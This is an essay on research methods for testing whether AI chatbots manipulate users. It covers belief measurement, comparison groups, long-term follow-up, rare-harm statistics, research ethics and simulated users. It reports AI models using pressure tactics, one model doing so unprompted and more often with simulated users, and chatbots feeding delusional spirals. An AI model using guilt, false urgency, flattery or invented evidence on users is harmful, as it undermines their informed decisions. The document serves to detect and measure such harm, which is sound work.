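A test should measure belief in a setting where the participant gains nothing by pleasing the AI or the researchers. Kassin and Kiechel used a stranger in the corridor for this. An online version could use a general survey from another organisation a few days later, with the question about the belief placed among thirty others. Participants would agree in advance to receive further surveys, and would learn at the end that this one was part of the test.

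For questions of fact, researchers can also pay people for accuracy, using a rule that gives them the highest expected payment when they state what they really believe. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that crime fell last year. The researchers offer her £1 minus a penalty. The penalty, in pounds, is the square of the gap between her stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if crime fell and 0 if it didn't. If she says 70 per cent, she loses 9p if crime fell and 49p if it didn't, so she can expect to receive 79p on average. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent to please the chatbot, her expected payment falls to 75p.

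Paying people for correct answers doesn't work for moral and political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried giving people a personal reason to think carefully. In one part of the study, participants named a real decision they faced, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 then argued against the option they were leaning towards, and their views shifted significantly more than those of a control group who chatted about an unrelated topic. Discussing a personal decision is much closer to how people use assistants than debating national policy is. It is also riskier, because a participant might act on GPT-5's argument, for example by resigning, before the researchers explain the experiment.

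Moore and colleagues also asked participants for their belief after every message. They used a computer to sort 84 of these records into two groups. The 44 people in one group had moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and the 40 in the other by about 44. The average across all 84 was about 23 points, which is far from the average of either group. The method would have split almost any data into two groups, so the result doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people, but the spread is a good reason to publish more than an average.

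Asking so often could bias the answers, because people may try to stay consistent with what they said two minutes earlier. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer only before and after.

Because Article 5 is about people's ability to make an informed decision, the test also needs to measure what participants know. After the conversation, they could take a short quiz on the facts that matter to their choice. If those who switched to the stronger supplement are less likely than the others to know that it has more side effects, the AI probably left them less informed. If they know about the side effects and still prefer it, the AI's influence looks more like ordinary persuasion.

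### Adding an action that costs something

Most of the rules also cover behaviour, and people can easily say they would sign or donate. A test should therefore let participants spend money or time they would otherwise keep. The amount has to be large enough to make them hesitate but small enough that losing it does them no harm.

In the Google DeepMind study, the campaign groups and investment funds were fictitious, and participants only thought they were giving up part of a bonus. The researchers stopped them from leaving the browser window so that they could not look the groups up. This kept the deception intact, but it also removed one of a user's best protections, checking with someone else. A test with real charities could let people search the web and phone a friend, and record whether they did.

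The petition in that study always matched the participant's final stated opinion, so someone who had agreed with the AI out of politeness would see only a petition for the AI's side. A better test would offer petitions for both sides, on a page that doesn't mention the earlier answer.

A test could also let participants choose how much to donate straight after the conversation, then change the amount the next day. If many of them take their money back, the AI obtained compliance that didn't last. Both amounts matter because fraudsters often need only the first decision.

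### Choosing the comparison groups

Separating the effect of pressure from the effect of the arguments takes at least four groups. The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Average change (points) | What the increase over the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and nothing to read | 1 | – |
| Static text for one side | 6 | The arguments |
| Honest AI arguing for the same side | 12 | Having a conversation |
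| The same AI with one pressure tactic | 14 | The tactic |

A company that tested only the first and last groups would find a difference of 13 points and might attribute all of it to manipulation, although the tactic accounts for only 2. If it skipped the first two groups, it would find only those 2 points and could miss how persuasive its model is without pressure.

The last two groups need the same rules about truthfulness, unlike in the Google DeepMind study. Their messages should also be similar in length and number of factual claims, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI forced to write short, slow messages lost much of its effect. If an AI uses half of each message to make the user feel guilty, it has less room for facts. The tactic might then look useless only because it had replaced something that worked better.

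Researchers also have to check that the honest AI is honest, since Google's model sometimes used pressure tactics without instructions to do so.

### Testing one tactic at a time

A better test than Google's would assign each of the eight tactics at random instead of letting the AI choose. It should also add flattery and invented evidence to the list.

Testing each tactic separately takes a lot of people. Suppose that 45 per cent of opponents change sides after talking to the honest AI, and 49 per cent do when it adds one tactic. A study would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. With eight tactic groups and one honest group, it would need around 22,000 people.

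Researchers could use fewer participants by testing all the tactics at once. For each participant, a computer would decide at random, with even odds, whether the AI uses each tactic. About half of all participants would therefore get any given tactic, such as appeals to fear. Around 4,900 people would be enough to estimate the average effect of each tactic. However, a typical conversation would contain four tactics, which might interfere with one another. Researchers could use this design to find the most effective tactics, then test one or two of them separately against the honest AI.

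An AI told to appeal to guilt won't always do so, and it may do it more often with some users than others. The main analysis should therefore compare users by the instructions the AI received, even if it didn't follow them. Otherwise a tactic could again look ineffective only because the AI used it mostly on stubborn users.

Testers also have to check which tactics the AI used. Akbulut and colleagues used 5,401 human and expert labels to help build an automatic judge for this, but validated it only on conversations about policy. A judge that detects false urgency in an argument about taxes may miss it in advice about a supplement.

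### Measuring again after weeks and months

An immediate measurement can greatly overstate an AI's lasting effect. In the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, so the immediate figure was about seven times the later one.

The factor of seven is uncertain. The plausible range for the later effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the overstatement could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 times. The factor also comes from arguments about British policy. Dividing every other persuasion result by seven would be a mistake, because a false memory or a belief about one's own health might fade faster or hardly at all.

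Two measurements can't show when the effect faded, either. Both columns in this table start at 12.9 and end at 1.9. The first assumes the effect halves every 3.6 months, and the second is invented.

| Time since the conversation | Steady fading (points) | Rapid early fading (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 week | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 month | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 months | 1.9 | 1.9 |

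The difference between 7.3 and 1.9 points is large for a campaign that starts three months before an election. Measuring after a week, a month and three months would show which pattern is closer to the truth. Researchers could ask different participants each time to avoid repeatedly reminding people of the conversation.

Participants who don't return can also bias the results. In the policy studies, people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to come back as those who had talked to a human, so dropout probably didn't create the AI's advantage. A test for severe harm can't assume equal dropout, because someone who has come to distrust everyone except his chatbot is unlikely to fill in a researcher's survey.

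### Repeating the sessions

Hackenburg and colleagues call for studies of repeated conversations, since many people use chatbots every day. If one conversation still has a 2-point effect after several months, ten conversations might have a 20-point effect, or the effect might stay at 2 points because people have already heard the arguments. A test could randomly offer participants one, five or twenty sessions and measure everyone on the same date. The chatbot should keep its memory of earlier sessions if the real product does.

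Participants must be free to stop, and the analysis must include those who do. Suppose 100 people start, 60 find the chatbot annoying and leave with their beliefs unchanged, and the other 40 shift their beliefs by 20 points. The average shift is 20 points among those who stayed and 8 among everyone who started. Both figures are useful because the first measures the effect on committed users and the second measures the effect of offering the product to a large group.

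### Tired, distressed and lonely participants

Researchers can learn whether tired people are more affected without keeping anyone awake, because some participants in any large sample will already have slept badly. Others will be anxious or seldom see friends. Researchers can record this with a short questionnaire before the first session, then randomly assign people within each group to the honest or the manipulative AI.

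Suppose the manipulative AI adds 2 points among well-rested people and 8 among those who slept less than five hours. Because the study assigned the AIs at random, the 8 points are a fair estimate of the tactics' effect on these tired people. The difference between the groups is weaker evidence that lack of sleep made people easier to manipulate. People who sleep badly are also more likely to work nights or be depressed, and either could explain why the tactics affected them more. A company deciding whom to protect may not need to know the reason, but a scientist testing Baron's theory does.

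Researchers can partly solve this problem by having the same person talk to the AI several times, sometimes after sleeping well and sometimes after sleeping badly. Her job and temperament stay roughly the same, so the researchers can compare her results across sessions.

Small groups limit all of this. If 5 per cent of 10,000 participants slept under five hours, that leaves 500, or 250 for each version of the AI. Comparing many groups will also turn up some differences by chance. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of their participants affected the AI's lead over human persuaders, and found only two that did after correcting for the number of tests. The lead was larger among people who disagreed at the start and among those who knew less about the issue.

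### What no cases among 10,000 people means

Average effects are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot in a test and nobody develops a severe delusion. If the true rate is p, each person has a probability of 1 − p of being unaffected, so the probability that all n = 10,000 participants are unaffected is (1 − p)^n.

| True rate | Chance of no case among 10,000 |
|---|---|
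| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

Researchers usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^10,000 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), which is about 0.0003. So even if 10,000 trials turn up no manipulation, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 300,000 of a billion users would be manipulated.

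If a study finds no cases, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of participants who used the AI. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 such participants without a single case. In a study of 10,000 people where a third read cards instead of using the AI, the limit would be about 4.5 in 10,000.

Even this limit is optimistic, because the formula assumes the researchers would notice every case. If they caught only half, the limit would double to 6 in 10,000. The formula also assumes that participants resemble real users and use the chatbot in the same way. A 15-minute conversation is poor evidence about what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day.

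### Why researchers can't create the worst conditions

The cases that worry people most involve someone who barely sleeps, has stopped seeing friends and talks to a chatbot until dawn. An experiment that randomly assigned people to those conditions would answer many questions that the prison studies left open, but Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible. They cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics.

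Researchers who exhaust people to see whether a chatbot can make them delusional are looking for harm, whereas harm in a drug trial is an unwanted side effect of something that may help patients. The participants also gain nothing from taking part. Consent doesn't solve these problems, because volunteers normally protect themselves by withdrawing, and exhaustion and manipulation could impair the judgement they would need to do so.

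Researchers also can't promise to undo the damage. After the Google DeepMind study, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on what had been false. This should be enough to correct a belief about an invented supplement, but it may do little for a person who has decided that the researchers belong to a conspiracy.

Even in mild experiments, debriefing conflicts with the follow-up. To find out whether a manipulated belief lasts three months, researchers would have to leave it uncorrected for three months. They could instead use the tactics to promote something true and harmless, such as a little-known fact about nutrition. They could also correct people immediately and measure what survives the correction, which is useful to know but doesn't show how long an uncorrected belief lasts.

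Milder strain is acceptable under supervision. Frenda and colleagues, for example, kept students awake for one night. Akbulut and colleagues similarly use small, harmless effects as a sign of possible larger ones. But nobody has shown that a month of poor sleep has thirty times the effect of one bad night, or that a tactic that shifts a choice between two supplements could also persuade someone to stop taking their medication.

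### Logs, incident reports and panels

Researchers can instead study harm they did not cause, using the logs companies hold of real conversations, including very long ones with people in distress. These logs are the best evidence of how chatbots behave over weeks of use, but they don't show what users privately believed. Logs from people who have already come to harm, such as the 19 users with delusional spirals, also lack a comparison group.

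A company could create a comparison group by giving a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users first. If signs of delusion then became more common in that half than in the other, the new version would be the likely cause. With millions of users, even rare events would occur often enough to count. The company would need to stop the rollout once it had reason to think one version was harmful. Outsiders would also need access to the results, because the company has an interest in finding no harm.

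Incident reports can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. Companies that sign the EU's Code have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Google says it uses monitoring after release to update its risk assessments. But reports don't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The number of reports can also double after a television documentary while the harm stays the same. The deadlines BCLP cites, two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, suit events with an obvious beginning, but a user who slowly loses touch with reality over three months may never produce an incident that anyone recognises.

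A long-term panel of the kind Morrin and colleagues call for would fill some of these gaps. Several thousand people would agree to share their chat logs and answer private questions every month, starting before they became heavy users. The researchers could also randomly assign some members to a less flattering version of the chatbot to test whether this reduces harm.

The people most at risk are probably the least likely to join the panel, and those who do may behave differently because they know someone will read their chats. The researchers would also have to step in if a member became suicidal or psychotic. They should, but the panel would then underestimate how badly things go when nobody is watching. With 10,000 members, it would also be no better at detecting rare cases than any other study of that size.

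### Simulated users

Simulated users are the cheapest substitute for human participants. A second language model plays the user, so a company can run thousands of conversations overnight without endangering anyone. But the views these models express don't change in the same way as people's beliefs.

Moore and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5, which gave real arguments, with a simple persuader that only repeated that the claim under discussion was true or that it was false. An ordinary language model playing the user moved about 8 points further in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, its belief rose from 2.7 to 3.0 per cent after GPT-5's arguments, but from 2.7 to 92 per cent after the repetition.

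A second simulated user, whose instructions described how its beliefs were connected, was no better. The persuader moved it 92 points when it started out almost certain that people convicted of serious crimes should not regain the vote, but could not move it at all when it started out almost certain that they should.

Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks several connected beliefs and updates them by explicit rules after each message. Its beliefs moved about 7 points less in response to repetition than to arguments. The choice of simulator also changed which persuader seemed most dangerous. Among five leading AI models and the repeating program, the program came second with the ordinary simulated user, first with the one that had extra instructions, and last with the new simulator. A company using either of the first two simulators might have concluded that a program repeating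 one sentence was more persuasive than most of the leading models.

The new simulator is promising, but there is little evidence that it resembles people. When another language model rated how human-like the conversations were, the new simulator scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and the ordinary simulated user scored about 65. But when Moore and colleagues compared the three simulators with the beliefs of 76 real people on one topic, all three did about equally well. They also tested the repeating program only on simulators, so the experiment doesn't show that people would resist it, though they probably would.

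Simulated users can also distort measures of a model's propensity to manipulate. Google's model used pressure tactics more often with simulated users than with real people, perhaps because the two groups write differently. A rate from simulated conversations is therefore a rough warning and needs to be checked against conversations with real people.

Simulated users are more useful for finding conversations that go wrong than for measuring changes in belief. A simulated user can play a teenager who mentions suicide, or a man who hasn't slept for three days and thinks his neighbours are spying on him. If the chatbot encourages the teenager's suicidal thoughts or the man's suspicions, the company has found a fault in its model and can fix it before it affects a real person. But the company learns very little about how a real man would respond from whether the simulated one ends up believing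 the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that if a simulator did respond like a person, it could also be used to train a chatbot to manipulate people. Test data carry a similar risk. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. Outside researchers therefore can't check which tactics appeared in most of the conversations.
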